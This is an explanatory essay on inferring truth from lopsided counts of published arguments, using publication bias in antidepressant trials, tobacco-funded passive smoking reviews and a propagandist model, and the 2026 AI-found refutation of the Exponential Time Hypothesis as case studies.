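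By these counts, 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) looked positive, compared with 50% of the trials in the FDA's files. The gap had shrunk from 43 percentage points to 21. Journals also exaggerated the drugs' benefit by less, 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.10. These figures are rough because they cover only four drugs, and the whole discrepancy came from the two older ones. Journals reported every trial of the two newest drugs accurately.

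The worst case was vilazodone, which succeeded in both of its published trials and failed in five unpublished ones. This is like the case of the advocate in the previous section who tolerates many failures before he finds his two arguments. The manufacturer could reply that three of the five failed trials tested only doses of 20 mg or less, while both successful trials used 40 mg. When Turner and colleagues restricted their analysis to doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration across the four drugs disappeared. But the FDA decides which doses to approve partly based on which ones succeeded, so this restriction tends to remove failures.

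Rule changes probably explain much of the improvement. Leading medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for most drug trials. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*. All the unpublished failures dated from before 2004. The 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later were all published, including nine that had failed.

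Even published failures were hard to find. Journals published 25 of the failed trials in the whole set. Ten of these appeared as successes, and eleven came with encouraging language, such as a "trend for efficacy". Only four articles said plainly that the drug had done no better than placebo. Other papers also cited successful trials about three times as often as failed ones, so a reader who finds studies by following references will see an even more lopsided literature.

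### Where the null results stop

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back their failed trials or the journals had rejected them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could distinguish the two. They followed 221 experiments from a US government-funded programme that puts researchers' questions to representative samples of Americans. Reviewers had approved every proposal before data collection began, and the programme required samples large enough to detect an effect, so weak design was unlikely to be the reason an experiment went unpublished.

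About 60% of the experiments with strong results, meaning that they supported their authors' hypotheses, were published in a journal or book, compared with about 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses failed. Most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor because their authors didn't write them up. This happened to 65% of all null results but only 4% of strong ones. Papers that were written had similar chances of publication, with 10 of 17 null papers and 56 of 87 strong ones published. With only 17 null papers, a moderate preference among editors for strong results could have gone undetected.

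Franco and colleagues also received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. Editors can therefore influence what researchers write up without rejecting anything, because researchers act on what they expect editors to want. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, likewise attributes most non-publication to investigators and sponsors who do not submit null results.

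Industry-funded reviews can bias a literature, but results can also go unpublished when no company has anything to sell. De Vries and colleagues report that 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health remained unpublished, and that these trials found markedly smaller benefits than the published ones.

### Detecting the gap without a register

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, later a co-author of the 2008 antidepressant study, named the problem of unpublished studies the "file drawer problem". In his worst case, as Sparks recounts in *Prying Open the File Drawer* (2009), the journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance. Statisticians have since developed ways to use published studies to estimate what went unpublished.

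The oldest widely used method is the funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision, which depends largely on sample size. If no studies are missing, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the true effect and large ones cluster near it, so the points form a funnel. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. If journals favour significant results, small studies with weak effects go unpublished and the funnel looks lopsided.

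The antidepressant trials are a good test of the method because the FDA's files show what was missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes a funnel plot of the published trials for each of the 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided. With about four published trials per drug, any asymmetry would be hard to see. Plotting all the drugs together shows severe asymmetry, but that is little help in judging any one drug. A funnel can also be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies, for instance if the small studies treated patients who respond better. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* that analysts' choices can make a non-experimental study look more precise than it is, which undermines corrections based on the funnel.

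Another approach is to fit a selection model to the published results. The analyst assumes a pattern for how true effects vary between studies and that non-significant results are less likely to appear, then estimates how much less likely. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, simulated literatures in which 70% of the non-significant results were missing and measured how often six tests detected the bias. Under conditions that suited them, the best two tests detected it in 83% and 95% of literatures with 1,000 studies. When a fifth of the significant findings were false and the chance of publication varied among the non-significant results, the same tests detected it in 33% and 21%. With 100 studies, both detected it in about 11%. A test that finds no bias is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

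Schimmack recommends estimating a range for the amount of bias instead, and prefers z-curve, a method he helped develop. In his simulations, z-curve's ranges contained the true amount 97% of the time. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) ran different simulations in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* and found that ranges calculated the same way were often too narrow.

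A more direct check is to compare ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the question and method before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. If ordinary studies also succeeded 44% of the time, the roughly 146 positive papers would imply about 186 negative results, but the sample contained only six. Researchers would have reworked some of the missing negative results into positive ones rather than withholding them. They may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, in which case the true gap is smaller.

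Recent estimates of publication bias differ greatly depending on where the results come from. Chen and colleagues analysed results from 326,060 abstracts in MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, and estimated that a significant result was roughly 7 to 25 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one. Many of the non-significant results missing from abstracts may be reported in the body of the paper or in another paper. In the Cochrane database, which collects systematic reviews of medical trials, they found no clear bias, and at most a two- to threefold advantage for significant results. Counting results by skimming abstracts is therefore much more misleading than using a thorough review.

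Publication bias remains in some reviews. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology*, applied a correction for it to more than 68,000 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The median effect fell from 0.24 to 0.13 standard deviations in medicine, from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. These corrections depend on assumptions about studies nobody has seen, so they are less reliable than a comparison with the FDA's files.

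### Why conceptual arguments are harder to count

None of these methods transfers easily to conceptual arguments. Nobody registers an attempt to think of an argument, so a reader who finds 48 essays for one side and three for the other is like someone who has only the first row of the table above and doesn't know how many attempts were made.

A failed attempt to find an argument also has no sample size. A failed trial with several hundred patients can be strong evidence that a drug does little. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives*, a 2026 study of leading medical journals, cites an analysis in which about 70% of the non-significant trial results favoured "no effect" by more than 10 to 1. If a philosopher spends a month looking for an argument and gives up, it is hard to say whether that failure is equally strong evidence or almost none. Funnel plots don't work for arguments either, because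 they need a measure of each study's precision.

Arguments have no agreed unit either. A trial's protocol defines what counts as one trial before the results are in, though a company can still merge two failed trials into one favourable article. An essayist divides the reasoning into separate arguments after seeing where it leads.

Unlike a failed trial, a failed search for an argument usually leaves nothing to publish. Someone who examines a worry for a week and decides it is unfounded has not necessarily found an argument for the other side. Even if everyone were honest and editors had no preferences, most of these failures would go unpublished. Registered reports would help less than they do in psychology, because an author can work out the conclusion privately before proposing the essay, whereas an experimenter has to wait for the data.

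Franco and colleagues' approach may be the easiest to adapt. They began with a list of funded projects and wrote to the researchers whose results they could not find. An organisation that pays people to think about a disputed question could keep a similar list and ask those who published nothing what they had concluded. This would miss anyone who never applied for money and depend on people's memories of work they had abandoned.

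## Passive smoking reviews: when the count follows the funding

Organisations that pay people to study a question often have a stake in the answer. Tobacco companies had a stake in whether passive smoking (breathing other people's tobacco smoke) causes disease. If it does, governments have a reason to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and these bans lead smokers to buy fewer cigarettes. By the mid-1990s more than a hundred articles had reviewed the evidence, and their conclusions differed.

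For *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings for English-language reviews published from 1980 to 1995, and found 106. Two assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Barnes and Bero counted review authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

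| Authors | Found harm | Found no harm | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ties | 2 | 29 | 94% |
| No known ties | 65 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 67 | 39 | 37% |

Authors with industry ties wrote 29 of the 39 reviews (74%) that found no harm. Barnes and Bero had also expected reviews that found no harm to be of lower quality and to come more often from proceedings without peer review. They ran a regression to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held fixed, and only industry ties were associated with finding no harm (odds ratio 88, 95% confidence interval 16 to 477).

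This figure is an odds ratio, but BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to find no harm. Bero makes a similar mistake in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later chapter on the industry's methods. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of 94 before regression adjustment. The probabilities were 94% and 13%, so affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

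The regression is also weaker evidence about quality than it seems, because the odds ratio of 1.5 had an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5. Quality could have mattered a great deal in either direction. The estimates for peer review, topic and year of publication were also close to 1, and only the one for year was at all precise.

Reviews that found passive smoking harmful outnumbered those that did not by 67 to 39. Without the reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry, the count was 65 to 10. The industry's reviews didn't change the majority view, but they made the question look much more open. Most of them should add little to a count of arguments, because reviews draw on the same studies, but a reader who tallied conclusions would have counted every one.

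### Paying for writing and choosing what to repeat

A funder can change the count by paying for more writing. In 1978 a polling firm advised the tobacco industry's trade association to develop and publicise medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting record a proposal for teams of scientists in key countries to review the literature or do research, "to keep the controversy alive". Bero reports that the industry also sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking that published their proceedings between 1965 and 1993, and that none of the 11 used peer review. Reviews made up 41% of the symposium articles, compared with 10% of a sample of journal articles, and 46% of the symposium articles agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% of the journal articles.

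The tobacco industry commissioned some research to rebut a particular scientist. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers in Japan had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. Tobacco companies objected that some of these wives might be smokers themselves. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (2002), used internal documents to trace how the industry produced a study supporting this objection. A tobacco law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant, Peter Lee, published the study in 1995 as sole author. One of the project's original Japanese investigators, who still had the data, reported that Lee's analysis omitted data that did not support the objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

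Money can also determine which true findings people hear about. A British study that Lee co-wrote in 1986 found that non-smokers married to smokers had about 1.1 times the usual risk of lung cancer. It had data on only 47 married non-smoking patients, so the result was compatible with anything from half the usual risk to 2.4 times. *The Times* ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and stated that the study involved over 12,000 people, and within three days an industry-funded body was using the report (Peto and Doll, *Passive smoking*, 1986). Lee's paper had also pooled all the published studies and estimated that passive smoking raised the risk by about 30%, as Peto and Doll pointed out in a later letter, *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986). The headline reflected the study's own result rather than this pooled estimate, which was also genuine and was based on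 much more evidence.

### A propagandist who shares only genuine results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model of this kind of selective sharing. Scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. They know the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse, but not which. Each starts with a random opinion. In every round, those who favour the new treatment try it on a fixed number of patients and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule.

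In the simulations, policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends every policymaker the ones in which the new treatment did worse than the old. He doesn't fabricate results or influence the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

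Some arithmetic with the model's assumptions shows why. Suppose 20 scientists each give the new treatment to ten patients per round, and it works 55% of the time. A policymaker who is unsure whether its success rate is 55% or 45% multiplies her odds on 55% by 11/9 for each success and divides them by 11/9 for each failure. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it moves her one step, a single factor of 11/9, towards the truth. By chance, 26% of studies have fewer than five successes, which gives the propagandist about five such studies per round. These average about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, so each moves her three steps the wrong way. To offset them, she would have to hear directly from 16 of the 20 scientists.

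The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Scientists | Patients per study | New treatment works | Misleading results per round | Scientists she must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 55% | 5.2 | 16 |
| 50 | 10 | 55% | 13.1 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 55% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 70% | 0.9 | 1 |

In the simulations, too, the propagandist does best when the true effect is small, the studies are small and each policymaker hears from few scientists. If policymakers listen to a fixed number of scientists, a larger field often makes things worse for them, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to use. A long scientific debate also helps him if his results outweigh what policymakers hear from scientists. Passive smoking fit the conditions of a small effect and small studies well. Peto and Doll thought it increased lung cancer risk by 20% to 50%, and a study with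 47 patients can easily miss an effect of that size.

Part of the propagandist's influence comes from repetition, because a policymaker may hear the same result from both him and the scientist who produced it. If she recognises the repeats, the number of scientists needed in the first row of the table falls from 16 to nine. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing the double counting reduced his influence, especially over policymakers with many contacts.

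The policymakers also take his reports at face value. A policymaker who knew how he chose them would be no more misled than the informed listener in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. Suppose he sends her five studies, two with four successes out of ten and three with three out of ten. At face value, they favour the old treatment by about 25 to 1. But if she knows that 20 scientists ran studies and that he forwards every result with fewer than five successes, she can infer that the other 15 studies had at least five each. Together, the 20 studies favour the new treatment by about 16 to 1.

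In another version of the model, the propagandist runs his own trials honestly but hides those that favour the new treatment. He does best by keeping the trials as small as possible. With 1,000 patients he could run 1,000 one-patient trials and publish the 450 or so failures, whereas a single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment. Weatherall and colleagues think he will often do better to publicise other people's results, which is cheaper and harder to dismiss as industry research.

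People with no stake in the answer can cause a milder version of the same effect. In their model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round and is the policymakers' only source. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. An even count of arguments may therefore reflect an editor's idea of fairness. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't prove that selective sharing delayed action on tobacco, and they rely for that on the internal documents that the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway studied.

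### Funding does not make a claim false

Funding from an interested party doesn't make a claim false. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This finding suited the companies because it gave lung cancer a cause other than smoking. Companies can also find researchers who already agree with them. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* describes a dispute over Harvard doctors who took sugar-industry money and blamed fat for heart disease. Their defenders replied that the doctors had blamed fat in earlier published work, and that the leading critic of sugar had money from the dairy and egg industries. Rejecting claims because of their funding would therefore mean rejecting both sides of this dispute.

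Data from a funded study can even be evidence against the funder's position. The 16 Cities Study, which the tobacco industry designed to head off workplace smoking bans, reported that people breathed little smoke at work compared with at home. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the analysis had lumped together workplaces that restricted smoking and those that did not. Presented differently, the same data showed substantial exposure at work. A reader who dismissed the study because of its funding would have missed that evidence.

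Opponents of smoking paid for research too. The World Health Organization's cancer agency began a large European study in 1988, which reported a 16% higher risk of lung cancer in non-smokers married to smokers. The American Cancer Society and a Californian tobacco research programme helped pay for Bero's chapter on industry manipulation. Bero herself expects public health groups to emphasise harm when they present risks.

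In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom defends a study of Californians that he and a colleague published in the *BMJ* in 2003. The study found no clear harm from passive smoking. It had tobacco industry funding, and the American Cancer Society called it part of an organised effort to confuse the public. Enstrom replies that the industry had no role in conducting, writing or publishing the study. That may be true, but whether the study was right depends on other things, such as how well it measured people's exposure to smoke.

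One check is to repeat an analysis without the industry-funded studies. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, includes studies that the tobacco and vaping industries paid for, and its conclusions did not change when the reviewers removed those studies. By contrast, removing the industry-affiliated reviews from Barnes and Bero's sample widens the lead from 67–39 to 65–10.

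### If the data had come out differently

Funders on both sides had preferences, but the sides differed in what they would have published if the data had gone against them. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany, and Philip Morris executives decided which of its findings to release. The laboratory published a study linking lung cancer to green tea, but not its finding that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The industry also paid for a review of smoking and sudden infant death that Lee co-wrote. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares the review's drafts with the published version and describes how the conclusions changed after Philip Morris executives commented on the first draft.

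Researchers without industry ties sometimes published results that suited the companies. Ten of their 75 reviews found no harm, and about a fifth of peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported results that were not statistically significant. Their conclusions also varied by disease. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) summarised 16 meta-analyses of 25 health problems and found a significantly higher risk for 11 of the problems and no significant link for eight.

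The side arguing that passive smoking is harmful had biases too. Non-significant results took about two years longer to publish than significant ones. The tobacco industry argued that this publication bias made independent reviews unreliable. Bero rejects the argument because some non-significant results were published, but that doesn't refute it, since the published results don't show how many others went unpublished. In *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (Quillette, 2023), an epidemiologist recalls seeing no clear link between passive smoking and lung cancer in an early study, and drawing no conclusion because there were so few cases. He says he then watched others treat studies, often poor ones, as further evidence of harm.

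If we accept that passive smoking is harmful, Barnes and Bero's figures give a rough idea of how much the difference matters. Affiliated authors found no harm in 94% of their reviews. If passive smoking were harmless, that figure could be at most 100%, so each of their reviews that found no harm multiplies the odds on "harmless" by at most 1.07. Authors without ties found no harm in only 13% of their reviews, so the limit for each of those is 7.5. Even if all 29 affiliated reviews that found no harm had been independent, their combined limit would have been about 7, slightly less than the limit for one such review by an author without ties.

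A reader in 1995 would have struggled to do this calculation. About three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who paid for them, and most of the industry's internal documents became public only after it settled lawsuits in 1998. Identifying the funder is still difficult. BMJ Group's *Tobacco funded research still appearing in top medical journals* reports that even publishers and universities that want to restrict tobacco ties struggle to trace the funding.

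## P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis: when one proof outweighs the count

Readers of the passive smoking reviews had good reason to ask who paid for each one. Funding matters much less in mathematics, because a correct proof settles a question no matter who wrote it or how many people argued for the other side. Until someone finds a proof, mathematicians defend their opinions with indirect arguments. Two linked questions about the limits of computers attracted decades of such arguments. One is still open, and the other was settled in October 2026, with the opposite answer to the one most specialists had assumed.

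A dinner party can illustrate both P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A cook chooses which dishes to serve from a list. Each guest states three wishes, such as "serve the fish" or "leave out the mushrooms", and is satisfied if the cook grants at least one. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether any menu satisfies every guest 3-SAT. Checking a proposed menu is quick, but finding one that works may not be, because each extra dish on the list doubles the number of possible menus. Ten dishes give 1,024 menus, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

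A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P versus NP asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed how to translate any problem in NP into problems of the same kind as the menu problem. A polynomial-time method for planning the menu would therefore prove that P equals NP, and a proof that no such method exists would show that they differ. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a correct answer.

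### The claimed proofs

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected claimed solutions on *The P-versus-NP page*, which he last revised in September 2016. Of its 116 entries, 62 claim that P equals NP and 50 claim that it doesn't. One of these claims both, depending on whether the reader accepts an axiom of arithmetic. According to Woeginger, experts have checked and accepted only one paper on the page, a 1988 proof by Mihalis Yannakakis that one approach to showing P = NP could never work. The proof leaves open whether P equals NP.

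If both sides had put in equal effort, the effort model's invented rates would turn a lead of 12 into odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of P = NP. That figure isn't believable, because the model assumes that true claims are easier to argue for, and a proof with a mistake in it is about as easy to write for one answer as for the other. The 62 entries also aren't distinct arguments. One was an April Fool's joke, four come from a single author who argues for inequality, and another author claimed to prove equality in 1996 and 2007 and inequality in 2011.

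The small lead for equality probably reflects what each answer requires. Proving that P equals NP takes one fast algorithm, which an amateur can write down and try out on small examples, while proving that they differ requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

Gwern observes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that flawed proofs in mathematics seem to have true conclusions much more often than false ones. Professional mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a claim before they can prove it, so even their failed proofs may be some evidence for it. But the claims on Woeginger's list did no better than chance, since between 45% and 55% of them are true whichever answer is right.

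### What specialists believe

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. The share who thought the two differ was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents he classed as experts, it was 99%.

Specialists' confidence that P and NP differ hardly affects the list of claimed proofs, because believing it is much easier than proving it. Gasarch said in *debunking proofs* (2009), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow, that he did not think anyone could yet prove it, and that most people in the field find it a waste of time to refute claimed proofs. When a claimed proof has no published reply, the most likely explanation is that no expert read it.

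Those who do read them tend to find the same mistakes. Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, recommends asking why the argument doesn't also apply to 2-SAT, the version of the menu problem in which each guest has two wishes. Computers solve 2-SAT quickly, so an argument that implies it is hard must be wrong, and Aaronson is fairly sure that every attempt he has seen fails this test. Peer review does not catch every mistake. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that a journal article claiming to separate P from NP made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

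The polls are better evidence than the list, but a hundred votes represent far fewer than a hundred independent reasons. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published reasons he had set out about two years earlier. One was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm for NP's hardest problems and failed. He was more persuaded by the fact that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. This second reason strengthens the first, because people who failed to find fast algorithms for scheduling or route planning were unknowingly working on the menu problem too. Other specialists know about the same failures, so their votes mostly repeat this evidence.

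### Many results from one assumption

Trying every menu for n dishes takes about 2ⁿ steps. As of August 2026, the fastest known algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the problem. For 100 dishes, that means roughly 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how fast algorithms for 3-SAT can become. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, P and NP differ. They could also differ if ETH is false, since 3-SAT could be too hard for polynomial time and still easier than ETH requires. A stronger version, SETH, states that as clauses are allowed to contain more variables, the running time of the best algorithms gets ever closer to that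 of trying every assignment.

Researchers used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. Fortnow gives examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One is finding a clique, such as a group of k people in a network of n who all know one another. If ETH is true, no algorithm for this is essentially better than checking every group of k people.

The number of papers in this literature is almost no evidence for ETH. A researcher can prove "if ETH is true, cliques are hard to find" whether ETH is true or false, so the theorem has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It would support ETH only if someone showed by other means that cliques are hard to find.

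The theorem does mean that a fast method of finding cliques would refute ETH. Everyone who had looked for such a method and failed had therefore tested ETH, perhaps without meaning to. Those failures are evidence for ETH, and the theorem only establishes that they are relevant.

The same theorems can mislead someone who wants to know whether finding cliques, or solving any of the other problems, is hard. Dozens of hardness results that assume ETH would all lose their support if ETH turned out to be false, even though they look like separate findings. As Fortnow points out, their conclusions may still be true.

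### What a failed search is worth

If ETH is true, every search for an algorithm that would refute it fails. If such an algorithm exists, a search finds it with some probability s and fails with probability 1 − s. A failed search therefore multiplies the odds on ETH by 1/(1 − s). That factor is 10 if the searcher had a 90% chance of finding an existing algorithm, but only about 1.1 if the chance was 10%.

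ETH went unrefuted for 27 years. The table shows how strongly this supports ETH, depending on the chance of finding a refutation in any one year if one exists.

| Chance of success per year | Chance of 27 failed years | Evidence for ETH |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5% | 25% | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 6% | 17 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.2% | about 410 to 1 |

Nobody knew which row applied, and some specialists said they were unsure. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80%, ETH 70% and SETH only 25%. A person who began with even odds on ETH in 1999 would have reached 70% by 2019 if a false ETH had about a 4% chance of being refuted each year. Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that one couldn't be completely confident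 in SETH and similar assumptions, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

The table treats each year as an independent attempt, which overstates the evidence for ETH. Suppose a refutation exists, and there is an even chance that it needs an idea nobody in the field will have. Otherwise, the chance of finding it is 10% a year. Twenty-seven years of failure then favour ETH by only 1.9 to 1 instead of 17 to 1. Further years of failure cannot raise that above 2 to 1, and more people trying the same methods would add little evidence.

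The literature had shown some sign of this problem. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, note that all three known families of algorithms for the general menu problem run into the same limit, which had led researchers to propose an even stronger hypothesis than SETH. This shared limit suggests a real barrier if the three families are really different, but it is closer to one failure than to three if they share a weakness.

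The lack of a known counterexample also supports a conjecture only if people have looked for one. Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026. Live in the Future quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said that most human effort had gone into proving the limit rather than disproving it. Decades without a counterexample were therefore weaker evidence than they looked, because few people had seriously tried to find one. Belief in a conjecture can discourage such attempts, since an ambitious researcher has little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample that colleagues think does not exist.

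### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that refutes ETH. The algorithm solves the menu problem with n dishes in roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for every c above zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. SETH implies ETH, so SETH fails too.

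The result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement and found that it does, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, OpenAI asked Williams to lead an outside effort to understand and present the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described a still simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

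The failed searches could not offset a correct proof. Each failure multiplies the odds by a modest factor, whereas the weight of a correct proof is limited only by the chance of a mistake in checking it. With a machine-checked proof and several independent rewrites, that chance is negligible. The number of earlier papers that assumed ETH makes no difference.

ETH was a claim about problems of every size. People who tried and failed to find a dramatically faster practical method still learned something about problems of ordinary size, and the refutation doesn't change that. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every menu unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (dishes and guests, in the example). No computer could store such a problem.

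In 1931 three editors published *Hundert Autoren gegen Einstein* ("A Hundred Authors Against Einstein"), an attack on the theory of relativity. Albert Einstein supposedly made a similar point in reply, saying that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough. Stephen Hawking repeats the remark in *A Brief History of Time* (1988) without giving a source, so his book is poor evidence that Einstein said it. The 1931 title is also an exaggeration, because the book contains short pieces by 28 authors and extracts from 19 others, and makes up the rest with a list of names.

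The reply, whoever came up with it, is right that one decisive objection would have been enough, although independent weaker ones can add up too. The better argument for relativity is that its opponents had looked hard for a decisive objection and had not found one. The strength of this argument depends on how good they were at physics.

### When the searchers change

Anthropic posted its own refutation of ETH, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, in the same month, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that the two companies reached the result independently. Two successes within weeks, after 27 years of failure, suggest that AI systems were far more likely to succeed than human researchers. The earlier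 failures were mostly evidence of what people could find with the methods they had.

A failure by one AI system can go out of date even faster. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls leaving a problem open in a 2016 paper. The problem was how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum states must play many copies of a game at once. He gave it to GPT-5.5, which made little progress, and about a month later he received a proof from OpenAI. A reader who had taken GPT-5.5's failure as a sign that the claim was false or out of reach would have had to change her mind within weeks.

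Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another assumption about hard problems, to take 10 to 20 years; it took seven months.

He also tried to adjust how long a failed search should last before it counts as evidence. He considered how fast a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers, which takes about n^ω steps for some unknown exponent ω. As he recounts in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), researchers lowered the best known upper limit on ω from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, although the slow progress before then might have suggested that the limit was already close to the true value.

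Gasarch decided that if nobody improved on 2.25 for 23 or perhaps 35 days, he would start to think it was the true value. For 35 days of failure to count as 4-to-1 evidence, as 27 years did at a 5% chance of improvement per year, the chance would have to be about 4% per day. That is a high rate to assume, even for AI systems in late 2026. He never had to rely on it, because OpenAI soon proved that 2.25 is optimal. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that this possibility had never occurred to him.

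To estimate such chances, a reader needs to know how often AI systems fail, and companies don't always publish that. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Unpublished trials raise the same problem, but here a register of attempts would be easy to keep because a computer can log every one.

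### How often conjectures turn out to be false

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples accounted for a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that humans had obtained over the past decade.

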